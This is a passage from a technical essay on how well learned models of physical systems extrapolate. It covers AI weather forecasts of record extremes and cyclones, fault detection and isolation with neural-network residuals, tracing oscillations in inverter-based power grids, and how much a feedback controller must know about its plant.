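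Across all conditions, most of the learned models had smaller temperature errors than HRES, and all of them had smaller wind errors. But for record-breaking weather, HRES had the smallest errors at almost every lead time. The learned models tended to underestimate these extremes, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues liken this to a soft cap on the forecasts and conclude that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

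The way these networks are trained may also explain this. Training typically minimises their squared error, and the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Suppose a town's record is 40 °C, and tomorrow has a 30% chance of reaching 42 °C and a 70% chance of reaching only 36 °C. The best forecast by this measure is 37.8 °C, so a network with exactly the right odds would still not forecast a record.

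Scoring forecasts only when a record has occurred also rewards exaggeration, because forecasts of records that never happen cost nothing. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues allowed for it with further tests that count false alarms, and HRES still came out ahead. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, returned to the question with forecasts for 2022, adding a learned model called Aurora. Their results for heat records were:

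| Model | Records missed | Forecast records that did not occur | Records forecast per record observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |

HRES missed the fewest records, but it also forecast 50% more records than occurred. When Biegert and colleagues used a score that penalises both false alarms and misses, the learned models did better than HRES at longer lead times. That score is also disputable, because it can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss, and someone who issues heat warnings might want misses penalised more heavily. The models' forecasts contained roughly the same information about extremes, except Pangu-Weather's, which contained somewhat less. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based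 Weather Models for Extreme Events*, recalibrated the forecasts before comparing them and found GraphCast and FuXi more informative than HRES in most settings.

Averaging explains why learned models forecast too few records, but does not by itself explain their larger errors when records occur. If the town reaches 42 °C, the average forecast is wrong by 4.2 K. A forecast drawn at random from the same two possibilities would be exactly right 30% of the time and wrong by 6 K otherwise, a root-mean-square error of 5.0 K. A physics-based run that was a fair draw would therefore do worse than the average forecast on record days. HRES did better, so it must either contain more information about those days or be biased towards extremes. It forecast too many heat records, which suggests a bias, but it forecast about the right number of cold and wind records and still generally had the smallest errors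 on them. Part of its advantage may come from the 2022 forecasts being checked against ECMWF's own analyses, and part may reflect a real weakness in the learned models.

### Forecasting the probability of a record

We can avoid much of this difficulty by comparing forecasts of probabilities. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, did so for temperatures over land in 2022. They compared operational versions of two learned models, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's ensemble, a set of 50 physics-based runs that differ slightly from one another. Their measure for the occurrence of records was the Brier score, the average of

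(probability forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the record fell and 0 if it did not. Three days ahead, GenCast's score for heat records was 21% better than the ensemble's, and WeatherNext 2's was 24% better. Between 39% and 45% of the records, depending on the lead time, were hotter than every one of the 50 physics-based runs. For GenCast the range was 11–21% and for WeatherNext 2 it was 9–17%.

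A simple statistical adjustment based on earlier years corrected much of the problem with the ensemble. After it, only 9–16% of the records were hotter than every run. But the adjustment improved the Brier score by just 14%, so the learned models still scored clearly better.

The ranking depends partly on which data the forecasts are scored against. ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records for 2022 and ECMWF's operational analysis contains 795,818, but they have only 317,268 in common. Developers had fine-tuned both learned models on the operational analysis, and those models beat the physics-based ensemble throughout when scored against it. Against ERA5, the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records at three days, though not at three and a half. Against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the learned models were ahead again, by 7% to 19%.

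For heat records, the best learned models were probably better than the physics-based ensemble of 2022. Wessel and colleagues caution that this result covers one variable in one year and does not rule out limits on extrapolation. A heat record in London might be an ordinary summer day in Madrid, so a model with global training data may not need to extrapolate far.

### Removing the strongest storms

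Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested extrapolation more directly by removing the extremes from the training data. They trained five versions of a neural network called FourCastNet on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015:

- One used all the data.
- One left out every sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hPa. This removed about a quarter of the data, including roughly all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5.
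- One left out a random quarter of the data but kept the strong cyclones, to check whether the smaller quantity of data mattered.
- Two left out the strong cyclones in a single ocean basin, either the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic.

They trained each version five times from different random weights and tested it on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, whose central pressures fell below 970 hPa.

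The version trained on all the data and the one with a random quarter missing both forecast these storms fairly well, though somewhat too weak. In forecasts from the version trained without strong cyclones, the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. If a storm was already stronger than any in its training data when the forecast began, this version predicted that the storm would weaken. The pressure stayed above 980 hPa in all 255 of its forecasts of Hurricane Lee (2023), but fell below 970 hPa in almost all the forecasts from the other two versions.

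The three versions were about equally accurate for global weather and weaker cyclones, so average scores would not have revealed that one of them would forecast a Category 5 hurricane as a moderate Category 3.

The single-basin versions did much better. They forecast that storms in the missing basin would intensify, often to well below 970 hPa, although less accurately than the version trained on all the data. Training on strong tropical cyclones in one ocean evidently helped with forecasting those in another. Every version also trained on many midlatitude storms with pressures below 988 hPa, but these did not help in the same way, apparently because their energy source is different. Midlatitude storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones get theirs mainly from the heat that condensing water releases.

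Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a physical relation between wind and pressure. Above the lowest layer of air, a cyclone approximately satisfies

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

where V is the wind speed around the centre, r is the distance from it, Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, g is gravity and f represents the effect of the Earth's rotation. Within about 200 km of the centre, the forecasts violated this balance, whether or not the training data included strong cyclones. So the violation cannot by itself explain the failure, because the version with all the data forecast the storms' strength fairly well despite it.

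### Learning from somewhere else

The storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024 was a natural test of the same question. An average of 60 mm of rain fell in 12 hours over a 100 km square around the city, compared with a maximum of 33 mm for that area in the training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, report that GraphCast and AIFS, a learned model from ECMWF, forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. FuXi got the timing and place right but forecast less than 33 mm. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the storm quite accurately.

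The area had experienced such southerly wind and such humidity before, but never together. The training data contained many similar storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, with at least as much rain. Sun and colleagues experimented with modified training data and analysed which regions influenced the forecasts. They concluded that the models had probably learned from those storms, a process they call translocation, and found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker storms.

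Learned models can forecast cyclones well when their training data include strong ones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) covers 178 tropical cyclones and reports that two operational learned models outperformed ECMWF's ensemble by a wider margin near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, the developers of WeatherNext Cyclones report that it forecasts intensity better than HAFS, a specialised physics-based model. They trained it on a database of past cyclones as well as on ordinary weather data. This is a good practical remedy for missing examples, but it does not show that a model trained only on weak storms can forecast strong ones.

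### Physics with learned parts

NeuralGCM, a hybrid model from Google, solves the equations for large-scale air motion and uses a neural network for smaller-scale processes such as cloud formation. One might hope that such a hybrid would be as accurate as a learned model on ordinary days and as robust as a physics-based model on extreme ones.

Wessel and colleagues tested it on 2020 temperatures at the 850 hPa pressure level, roughly 1.5 km up. It beat ECMWF's ensemble at most thresholds for extreme heat, but for records the difference was not statistically significant. Temperature at that height is easier to forecast than near the ground, so we cannot compare this result directly with those for GenCast and WeatherNext 2. The test does not yet show that a physical core helps with records.

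Predicting a changed climate is a harder test than predicting a record at one place. When Dmitrii Kochkov and colleagues introduced NeuralGCM in 2024, they acknowledged that it does not extrapolate to substantially different future climates. The laws of motion in its core would still hold in a much warmer world, but the neural network that represents clouds and rainfall was trained only on the climate of recent decades.

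## Diagnosis: detecting a fault and finding its cause

A fault often takes a plant outside the conditions that the model's data covered. The model's forecast is then less accurate, but the size of the error can help with diagnosis by showing that something has changed. Fault detection is establishing that something has gone wrong, while fault isolation is finding which component or cause is responsible.

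Both usually start from a residual, which is the measured output minus the model's output:

r[k] = y[k] − ŷ[k]

While the plant is healthy and the model is accurate, the residual stays close to zero. Noise keeps it from being exactly zero, so engineers choose a threshold J and raise an alarm when |r| exceeds it.

Suppose one-hour forecasts for the heated room have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 K. A threshold of 2.58 standard deviations, or 0.26 K, then gives a false alarm in 1% of healthy hours, or about one every four days. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more faults. If a heater set to 4 kW loses 10% of its output, the next reading is only 0.1 K too low, and most hours pass without an alarm. In free run, the error caused by the same loss grows to 2 K. Adding up successive one-hour residuals also helps detect the fault, because the noise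 tends to cancel while the effect of the steady loss accumulates.

None of this requires knowledge of faults. An accurate model of normal behaviour can reveal any fault that moves the output far enough from the forecast, including one that nobody has thought of. But a model can forecast accurately and still fail to reveal a lasting fault. With the rule "same as last hour", the residual would return to zero once the room had settled, even at the wrong temperature.

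### Two faults with the same symptom

Suppose it is 0 °C outside and the heater is set to 4 kW. With R = 5 K/kW and C = 4 kWh/K, the healthy room settles at 20 °C. One day it settles at 10 °C instead. An open window that halves R could cause this, and so could a heater that delivers only 2 kW of the 4 kW on its dial. The residual from a free-run simulation ends at −10 K in both cases, so we can detect the fault with the model of the healthy room but cannot isolate it.

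Under either fault, the room settles at T_out + 2.5P, where P is the power on the dial, so we can't tell the faults apart from settled temperatures alone, whatever the heater setting or weather. But the temperature changes at different speeds, because the window halves the time constant, RC, to 10 hours, while the heater fault leaves it at 20.

| Condition | Settled temperature | Time constant | Temperature 10 hours after the fault |
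|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 20 °C | 20 h | 20.0 °C |
| Window open | 10 °C | 10 h | 13.7 °C |
| Heater at half output | 10 °C | 20 h | 16.1 °C |

Engineers call the pattern of symptoms that a fault produces its fault signature. They usually write signatures as a table of ones and zeros, with a 1 wherever a fault should trigger a test:

| Fault | Wrong settled temperature | Wrong time constant |
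|---|---|---|
| Window open | 1 | 1 |
| Heater at half output | 1 | 0 |

If nobody was recording when the fault began, we can still measure the time constant by switching the heater off. Ten hours later, the room will have cooled from 10 °C to 3.7 °C if the window is open, and to 6.1 °C if the heater was at fault.

Whoever wrote this table had to know that an open window changes R, that a heater fault does not, and that neither changes C. Nobody could have learned this from a record of the healthy room. Suppose that the heater drops to half its output and somebody also drains a large water tank that provided half the room's heat capacity. R is still 5, but C is now 2, so the time constant is 10 hours and the room settles at 10 °C, just as it does with the open window. Nobody could tell the two cases apart under any heating schedule or weather, for the same reason that nobody could determine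 the boiler's efficiency from any record.

A more ordinary combination is an open window and a heater at half power. The room then settles at 5 °C with a time constant of 10 hours. This combination has the same ones in the table as the open window alone, but the numbers distinguish the two cases if C has not changed, because a window open wide enough to bring the room down to 5 °C by itself would shorten the time constant to 5 hours.

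### Choosing which equations to check

Engineers can isolate a fault without predicting how a broken component would behave. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) describes consistency-based diagnosis, which Ray Reiter first formalised in logic. The engineer models only how each component behaves when it works. If the observations contradict that model, a diagnosis is a smallest set of components such that assuming they are faulty removes the contradiction.

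The method needs a description of the plant's separate parts, because a single black-box model of the whole plant can be used to diagnose only that the plant is faulty.

Structural analysis applies this idea to equations. In Jung (2019), in *Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals*, the example is a simulation of two water tanks, one draining into the other, with sensors for both levels and both outflows. Four statements describe the upper tank:

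- The level changes according to the pump flow and the outflow.
- The outflow depends on the level.
- The level sensor shows the level.
- The flow sensor shows the outflow.

There are two unknowns, the true level and the true outflow. Two of the statements are enough to calculate them and a third provides a check, so any three statements give a residual. Each residual leaves out one statement, and should therefore ignore a fault in the component that the statement describes:

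| Residual | Leak | Blocked outlet | Faulty level sensor | Faulty flow sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outflow, predicted from the measured level | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Level, predicted from the pump flow and the measured outflow | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Outflow, predicted from the pump flow alone | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Level, predicted from the pump flow alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each column is different, so in principle these four residuals can isolate all four faults. The table depends only on which quantities appear in which statement, so it would be the same if the outflow followed a law other than the square root of the level.

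This lets neural networks model the unknown laws. For example, the network that predicts the level from the pump flow has one state, and its only inputs are the pump flow and its own previous estimate of the level. Jung trained seven residuals of this kind, covering both tanks, using only fault-free data.

Jung then simulated a leak in the upper tank. Two residuals clearly reacted, and the only statements they had in common were about the changing level and the flow sensor, so the possible causes were a leak and a faulty flow sensor. A third residual should also have reacted, which would have left only the leak, but it barely changed, perhaps because its network was not accurate enough. When he simulated a blockage in the lower tank's outlet, the method again left two possible causes, the outlet and the lower level sensor. This is a good result for networks trained only on fault-free data,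 although two simulated faults are a small test.

The method draws conclusions only from residuals that react. If one fails to react, the list of possible causes is longer than necessary but still contains the true one. A false alarm is more harmful. If the residual that predicts the lower tank's level from the upper one's had also raised an alarm during the leak, the three residuals would have had no statement in common. The engineer would then have had to look for two simultaneous faults when the leak was the only one.

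### Structured networks on a truck and an engine

Jung applied the approach to a real engine in *Residual Generation Using Physically-Based Grey-Box Recurrent Neural Networks For Engine Fault Diagnosis* (2020) and automated the design of the networks in *Automated Design of Grey-Box Recurrent Neural Networks For Fault Diagnosis* (2022). The networks again take their connections from the physics and learn their functions from the data.

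*Analysis of Numerical Integration in RNN-Based Residuals for Fault Diagnosis* (2023) gives an example from the system that injects urea into a truck's exhaust to reduce nitrogen oxides. The network for the pressure in the dosing unit receives that pressure, the measured pressure just after the pump and the dosing signal, but not the pump speed. A blocked filter before the pump may lower the pressure after it, but the network receives the lower value as an input, so its residual should stay near zero.

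Mohammadi, Krysander and colleagues (2025) report the fullest results in *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems*. They tested structured networks on simulated tanks, the truck system and the air path of a turbocharged petrol engine. The engine is hard to diagnose because the turbocharger links the exhaust to the intake, so a fault almost anywhere affects several measurements. The four engine faults were a leak in the intake manifold and errors in two pressure sensors and one air-flow sensor.

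For each residual they trained several LSTM networks on fault-free data. Every network predicts both a value and the variance of the noise around it. If the networks disagree strongly with one another, the plant is probably in unfamiliar conditions, and the method withholds judgement. Otherwise it raises an alarm when

|r| > 2.58 σ

where σ is the predicted standard deviation, so the threshold is wider when the networks expect more noise. The results were:

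| Plant | Healthy samples with an alarm | Faulty samples without an alarm | Reactions where none should occur | Expected reactions that did not occur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tanks | 1.2% | 16.8% | 2.2% | 43.8% |
| Truck exhaust system | 3.7% | 50.9% | 4.0% | 72.9% |
| Engine | 0.5% | 38.4% | 0.4% | 67.3% |

The first two columns of percentages concern detection. Missing 38% of the engine's faulty samples is less serious than missing 38% of its faults, because there are 20 samples a second and a lasting fault produces many faulty samples. The last two columns concern the pattern of reactions needed for isolation. On the engine, residuals very rarely reacted to faults they should ignore, but they failed to react in about two-thirds of the samples where they should have. The system therefore seldom excluded the true cause, but often had too little evidence to exclude the others.

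Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately accepted some of these misses. With a fixed threshold and no check for unfamiliar conditions, the engine's false alarms rose from 0.5% to 2.5% of healthy samples, while missed samples fell only from 38.4% to 34.6%.

Neither they nor Jung compared the structured networks with a plain network trained on the same data, so their results don't show how much the physical structure contributed. There is good reason to expect it to help with isolation, because a plain network that predicts one pressure from all the other signals may give a large residual when any of those signals is faulty. *Sensor Fault Detection and Isolation in Autonomous Nonlinear Systems* (2023) reports a related difficulty with a learned observer, a neural network that estimates the plant's whole state from its sensors. The observer method isolated several kinds of sensor fault, but when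 a fault developed smoothly in one sensor, it detected the fault without isolating it.

A network with the right connections can still produce the wrong signatures. In the tank simulation, a partial blockage after the lower tank kept triggering a residual that should not have responded to it. Mohammadi and colleagues attribute this to the network having learned a statistical correlation between its signals instead of the true relation. Such a correlation can hold throughout healthy operation and break down when a fault occurs. The thermostat similarly allowed a model in which heating cools the room to fit perfectly. Two networks can therefore predict healthy behaviour equally well even though only one of them is useful for finding a fault.

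As a remedy, they suggest also training each residual on data from faults in other parts of the plant. For example, a blockage after the lower tank leaves the upper tank's equations intact, so the data still count as normal for a residual that checks only those equations. This breaks up misleading correlations, but someone has to collect data from the faults and know which equations each fault leaves intact.

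### Classifiers trained on known faults

If engineers have records of past faults, they can train a classifier on them. For the room, it could learn from a few examples that a temperature below about 15 °C ten hours after the fault means an open window, and a higher one means a weak heater. It would not need R, C or a heat balance.

Khorasgani, Farahat and Gupta (2021), in *Data-driven Residual Generation for Early Fault Detection with Limited Data*, argue that for many complex systems it is not feasible to build highly accurate physical models and keep them up to date, so they generate residuals automatically from normal operating data. Someone still has to use labelled faults to connect those residuals to components before a technician knows what to repair.

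*Data-Driven Fault Detection and Isolation Enhanced with System Structural Relationships*, by Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, describes the winning entry in a 2025 competition that used the same kind of engine data. Competitors had data from 25 driving cycles. Two were healthy, two had a leak of 4 or 6 mm, and 21 had one of three sensors reading up to 20% too low or 15% too high.

The winners detected faults with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its inputs and then tries to reconstruct them. They trained it on healthy cycles, so a poor reconstruction suggests a fault. They raised an alarm only when the autoencoder had flagged at least 80% of the last seven seconds, so that single noisy samples would not trigger one.

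To isolate faults, the winners trained four small networks with inputs chosen by structural analysis. In theory, the pattern of large and small residuals from these networks is enough to separate all the faults. Noise and limited data made this unreliable in practice, so they passed the residuals to a classifier trained on labelled faults. This is strong evidence for classifiers, because the winners needed the labels even though the physical signatures were available.

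On the competition's original data, the system detected 87% of faulty samples without a false alarm. When it detected a fault, it gave the correct cause an average probability of 73.8%, compared with 25% for guessing among four. On a new driving cycle, this average fell only to 66.2%. The detection rate rose to 100%, but the autoencoder also raised many false alarms on healthy data, so the higher rate is little evidence of better detection. The part of the system with physical structure therefore transferred better than the part without it, although the comparison is imperfect because the two parts did different jobs and the average probability covers only faults that the autoencoder had already detected.

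Coursey and colleagues held back new sizes of familiar faults for testing. A new kind of fault poses a different problem for a classifier. If the classifier's probabilities for four causes must add up to one and the true cause is a fifth, every answer it can give is wrong.

A diagnosis can fit the measurements and still be wrong if the true fault is not among the candidates. Suppose the room's thermometer suddenly starts to read 10 K too low. Its readings settle at 10 °C and respond to changes in heating with a time constant of 20 hours. A classifier that uses these two measurements, and was trained only on window and heater faults, will diagnose a heater fault. Our signature table would lead to the same mistake, because it has no row for the thermometer. We can avoid this by adding the thermometer to the candidates and finding a test that distinguishes it from the heater. One such test is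 to turn the dial up by 1 kW, which raises the reading by 5 K if the thermometer is at fault, but by only 2.5 K if the heater is.

Jung's tank simulation is the closest available test of faults missing from the training data, because its networks had never been trained on any fault. In both cases, the method narrowed the possible causes to two, including the true one. Jung did not test a classifier on the same task, so the simulation does not compare the two approaches.

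Jung and Krysander propose a framework that accommodates both residuals and classifiers, and they stress that every diagnosis depends on assumptions about the possible faults and their effects. It seems sensible to use the residuals to decide which components could still be faulty, and a classifier to rank the known faults among them. A component would then stay on the list even if the classifier had no label for its fault.

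### Tracing an oscillation in a power grid

In electricity grids, the people who need a diagnosis may already have an accurate model. Wind farms, solar farms and batteries connect to the grid through inverters, electronic devices that convert their output to alternating current. Physics largely determines how a conventional generator behaves, but an inverter's behaviour depends mostly on its control software. Inverters can produce oscillations by interacting with each other and with the rest of the grid, and operators around the world have reported unstable ones.

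*Participation Analysis in Impedance Models* (Zhu, Gu et al., 2021) reports that manufacturers regard their control algorithms as trade secrets and prefer to give grid operators closed models, usually as compiled program files. An operator can simulate the grid very accurately with these files, but the simulation may show that the grid will oscillate after a line fails without showing which device is responsible. The operator could learn something about the cause by changing one device at a time and rerunning the simulation, but such simulations are slow and a large grid has many devices and settings.

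Zhu and colleagues' grey-box method starts from impedance, the ratio of voltage to current at a device's terminals, measured over a range of frequencies. An engineer can measure it by adding a small disturbance and recording the response, without opening the device or inspecting its software.

Seen from one device, the grid forms a loop with two impedances, Z_k for the device and Z_g for everything else. A small extra voltage in the loop drives a current through the admittance

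Y(s) = 1/(Z_k(s) + Z_g(s))

where s is a complex number that describes both the frequency of an oscillation and how fast it grows or dies away. If the two impedances add up to zero at some value λ, current can oscillate in the loop with nothing driving it. This λ is one of the grid's modes, and also an eigenvalue of its full state-space model. The oscillation grows if the real part of λ is positive and dies away if it is negative.

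To find out how much the device affects the mode, Zhu and colleagues calculate how far λ moves when the device's impedance changes slightly:

Δλ ≈ −ρ ΔZ_k(λ)

Here ρ is the residue of Y at λ, a standard quantity in complex analysis that is unrelated to the residuals used to detect faults. Engineers can estimate λ and ρ from the measured curves. In the simplest case, a coil and a resistor with a total impedance of 2 + s, λ is −2 and ρ is 1. Adding 0.1 ohm should therefore move λ to −2.1, which is where the new impedance, 2.1 + s, is zero. A three-phase grid needs two-by-two matrices in place of these single numbers, but the principle is the same.

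The method has three layers:

| Layer | What the operator needs | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The impedance of every device, and of the network that connects them | The largest effect each device could have on the oscillation |
| 2 | The same data, with the assumption that the device grows or shrinks without changing its design | Whether more of the device would damp the oscillation or strengthen it |
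| 3 | How the device's impedance responds to each of its internal settings | Which setting to change, and in which direction |

Layer 3 requires information from the manufacturer, but much less than the full design. The manufacturer can supply a table of sensitivities and keep the algorithm secret.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated 68-node grid with six added wind farms and an inverter in place of one generator. They deliberately mistuned the inverter and two of the wind farms. The method traced a 13.1 Hz oscillation to the inverter, and linked a 19.4 Hz oscillation to the two mistuned wind farms and a conventional generator. Layer 2 showed that a larger generator would damp the 19.4 Hz oscillation, while larger wind farms would make it worse. Layer 3 traced the wind farms' part to their current controllers, whose settings were among those Zhu and colleagues had altered.

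They then changed the settings as the method recommended, and the oscillations died away faster. Changing the inverter's setting in the opposite direction made the grid unstable. These successful predictions about interventions are much better evidence of a cause than a close fit to a record. The test still favoured the method, because they calculated the impedances from known equations instead of measuring them on real equipment.

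Engineers cannot use the method to reconstruct the secret algorithm, and different algorithms may have the same impedance. The method describes small disturbances around one operating condition, so engineers still need the full simulation for large ones such as a short circuit. They have to repeat the calculation in small steps for a big change in a setting, and this does not work for settings that switch between separate options. If two modes nearly coincide, engineers cannot distinguish them with the calculation until they change a parameter enough to separate them. Measuring impedances is also slow and sensitive to noise.

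Adding disturbances to a working grid may be unwelcome too. In *Explainable Eigenvalue-Based Identification of Inverter Dynamics*, Qing, Singh and Batzelis try to identify an inverter's modes from ordinary operating data. Their neural network converts the measurements into hidden states and advances them in time with a linear equation. The eigenvalues of that equation give the modes, whichever hidden states the network learns. The researchers train the network about 50 times from different starting points, group similar eigenvalues and take the median of a group for each mode.

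They tested this on simulated data from two inverters, each connected separately to an ideal grid. For the inverter that follows the grid's frequency, the method estimated the main oscillation's eigenvalue as −10.6 ± 29.1j, compared with a true value of −10 ± 30j. It did not reliably recover the faster modes, probably because the operating data hardly excited them. For the inverter that sets its own frequency, the error in the main frequency was 34%.

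Qing and colleagues emphasise that their method correctly identified both inverters as stable, while two black-box methods wrongly predicted instability. But they trained their method with a penalty on every unstable eigenvalue, because the data came from stable operation. The correct result is therefore weak evidence that the method would recognise an inverter about to become unstable. A test with one inverter on an ideal grid also cannot show whether operating data are enough to trace an oscillation to one device among many.

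## Control: how much a good controller must know about the system

With Zhu and colleagues' method, an operator can stabilize a power grid without a full description of it, and many controllers need even less information. This casts doubt on the first premise of the three-step argument, that a controller that controls a system well contains a model of it. A controller that keeps measuring its errors can correct them without predicting them.

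### Plants that look alike and plants that behave alike

In feedback control, the controller compares the plant's output with a target and calculates the input from the difference. The simplest version is unit feedback, in which the difference itself is the input:

u = r − y

where r is the target. Karl Johan Åström and Richard Murray's textbook *Feedback Systems* uses three plants to show how much this can change, and JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?* works through them in code. Multiplying by s stands for taking the rate of change, so 100/(s + 1) is short for dy/dt = −y + 100u. Each factor of 0.025s + 1 in plant B adds a lag of 0.025 seconds.

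| Plant | Output when the input steps from 0 to 1, without feedback | Output with unit feedback and a target of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A: 100/(s + 1) | Levels off at 100 | Settles at 0.990 |
| B: 100/((s + 1)(0.025s + 1)²) | Levels off at 100, never more than 4.5 below A | Oscillates more and more widely |
| C: 100/(s − 1) | Grows without limit and passes 600 within 2 seconds | Settles at 1.010 |

Without feedback, A and B are hard to tell apart. JuliaControl adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 to A's output and notes that it would be very difficult to tell which of the two fits the data better. That is true by eye, but a formal comparison would usually pick the right one, though only if somebody had thought of the extra lags and included B as a candidate.

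The similarity of A and C under feedback is easy to explain. If we substitute r − y for u, A becomes

dy/dt = −101y + 100r

and C becomes

dy/dt = −99y + 100r

The feedback contributes −100y in both cases. Without feedback, the plant is stable if its own contribution is −y and grows without limit if it is +y. With feedback, that difference in sign changes the total by about 2%.

B fails because, at about 6.5 cycles per second, its response lags half a cycle behind its input, so a correction meant to reduce an error increases it instead. B also multiplies a wave of this frequency by 1.19, so an oscillation grows each time it goes round the loop. This weakness barely shows in the step response, because B multiplies a constant input by 100, and 1.19 is only about 1% of that.

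A common measure of the difference between two plants is the largest gap between their responses to a sine wave of any frequency. For A and B it is 4.84, and for A and C it is infinite, which is the wrong way round for anyone who plans to use feedback. The ν-gap avoids this. At each frequency it compares the responses G₁ and G₂ by

|G₁ − G₂| / √((1 + |G₁|²)(1 + |G₂|²))

and takes the largest value, or 1 if the plants' unstable behaviour differs in a way that feedback would not hide. For a constant input, A and C have responses of 100 and −100, and the formula gives 200/10,001, or 0.020. This is the largest value for that pair. For A and B the ν-gap is 0.888. A controller that stabilises one plant with a margin of m, measured on a matching scale, also stabilises every plant within a ν-gap of m.

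With a feedback gain of 0.2 instead of 1, Plant B is comfortably stable, but it settles at 0.952 instead of the target of 1. If this error is acceptable, a designer who doesn't know about the lags can still control the plant by choosing a low gain. The designer needs to know more about the plant when the output must follow the target more closely.

### Where a model has to be accurate

We can calculate how much an error in a model matters under feedback. Let G be the plant, M the model and K the gain of the controller. The response to the target is GK/(1 + GK) for the plant and MK/(1 + MK) for the model, and the difference is

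(G − M)K / ((1 + GK)(1 + MK))

The loop divides the model's error by a very large number at frequencies where GK and MK are large. It magnifies the error where they are close to −1, as they are for plant B near 6.5 cycles per second.

The heated room is a less extreme example. Suppose the controller sets the heating power to 4 kW for every degree the room is below 20 °C, and it is 5 °C outside. With R = 5 K/kW, the room settles at 19.3 °C. If R were 10 K/kW, it would settle at 19.6 °C. Without feedback, a constant 3 kW would heat the first room to 20 °C and the second to 35 °C. With feedback, therefore, a designer whose value of R was wrong by a factor of two would hardly notice the error in the settled temperature. The designer would notice an unsuspected delay in the thermometer much sooner, because a delay limits how high the gain can be.

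Michel Gevers, Håkan Hjalmarsson and others developed identification for control, a branch of system identification that fits models specifically for designing controllers. Because any simple model will be wrong somewhere, the engineer designs the experiment and the fit so that the errors fall where they have little effect on the feedback loop. Often the engineer collects data while a controller is running, fits a model, uses it to design a better controller, and repeats the process. The resulting model may be excellent for designing the controller but poor for most other purposes.

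Success in control therefore validates a model only where errors would affect the loop's performance, and the rest of the model could be badly wrong. If an engineer designed a controller for plant A from the equation of plant C, the loop would work almost exactly as planned. The engineer might then wrongly conclude that plant A would run away with the controller off.

### Controllers with no equation inside

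So far the designer has had a model, even if a poor one, but a thermostat does not need one. With 5 °C outside again, a thermostat that switches a 4 kW heater on at 19.5 °C and off at 20.5 °C will keep the room in this band for any R above 3.9 K/kW and almost any C. It contains two temperature settings and a switch, which are the same in a draughty house as in a well-insulated one. Its design does assume that heating warms the room and that the heater is strong enough, but these facts are a very small part of a model of the room.

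The most common industrial controllers, PID controllers, calculate the input from the error e = r − y:

u = K_p e + K_i ∫e dt + K_d de/dt

PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative. The integral keeps changing as long as there is any error, so if the loop settles, it settles exactly at the target. In this way, the controller reaches the right heating power for the room without containing a value for R.

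Engineers can also tune these controllers without a model. In 1942, John Ziegler and Nathaniel Nichols recommended raising the proportional gain until the output oscillates steadily, then using half that gain if the controller has only a proportional term. Plant B starts to oscillate at a gain of 0.84, with a period of 0.15 seconds. A gain of 0.42 is stable and brings the output to 0.977. Infinitely many other plants start to oscillate at the same gain and with the same period, so the engineer could not reconstruct plant B from these two numbers.

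A controller that works directly from recorded data is a more difficult case. In 2005, Jan Willems and colleagues proved a result now called the fundamental lemma. If a plant is linear and controllable, and its recorded input has varied enough, every stretch of inputs and outputs the plant can produce is a weighted sum of stretches from the record. In 2019, Jeremy Coulson, John Lygeros and Florian Dörfler used this lemma to build a controller called data-enabled predictive control, or DeePC. At each step, it looks for a weighted sum that matches the recent inputs and outputs and has the best future, then applies the first input of that future.

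The heated room shows how this works. With temperatures measured from a constant outdoor temperature, suppose that the record contains these two hours:

| Start | Heating | One hour later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 K | 4 kW | 0.98 K |
| 10 K | 0 kW | 9.51 K |

We want to hold the room at 15 K. Multiplying the second row by 1.5 gives the right starting temperature, but only 14.27 K an hour later. To supply the missing 0.73 K, we add 0.75 times the first row, which brings in 0.75 × 4 = 3 kW of heating. This is the correct heating power, and we found it without calculating a, b, R or C.

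DeePC does use a model, in the form of recorded data and a rule for combining its rows. If the plant is linear and the data are clean, these predict everything that the fitted equation would, though nobody could read them as a law. With noisy data, the method needs extra penalties and the equivalence is only approximate. The thermostat is the better counterexample to the first premise, because it contains nothing from which we could predict the room's temperature an hour from now.

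### The good regulator theorem

The best-known argument for the first premise is in a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System." They consider a regulator that chooses a response to each state of a system. The state and the response together determine the outcome, and a regulator is good if it makes the outcomes as predictable as possible, meaning that it minimizes their entropy.

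A good regulator does not need to choose its responses at random. If it alternated between two responses with different outcomes in the same state, it could make the outcomes more predictable by always choosing one of them. If the two responses had the same outcome, alternating would be needlessly complicated. The simplest good regulator is therefore a rule that assigns one response to each state of the system. Conant and Ashby call this rule a model of the system.

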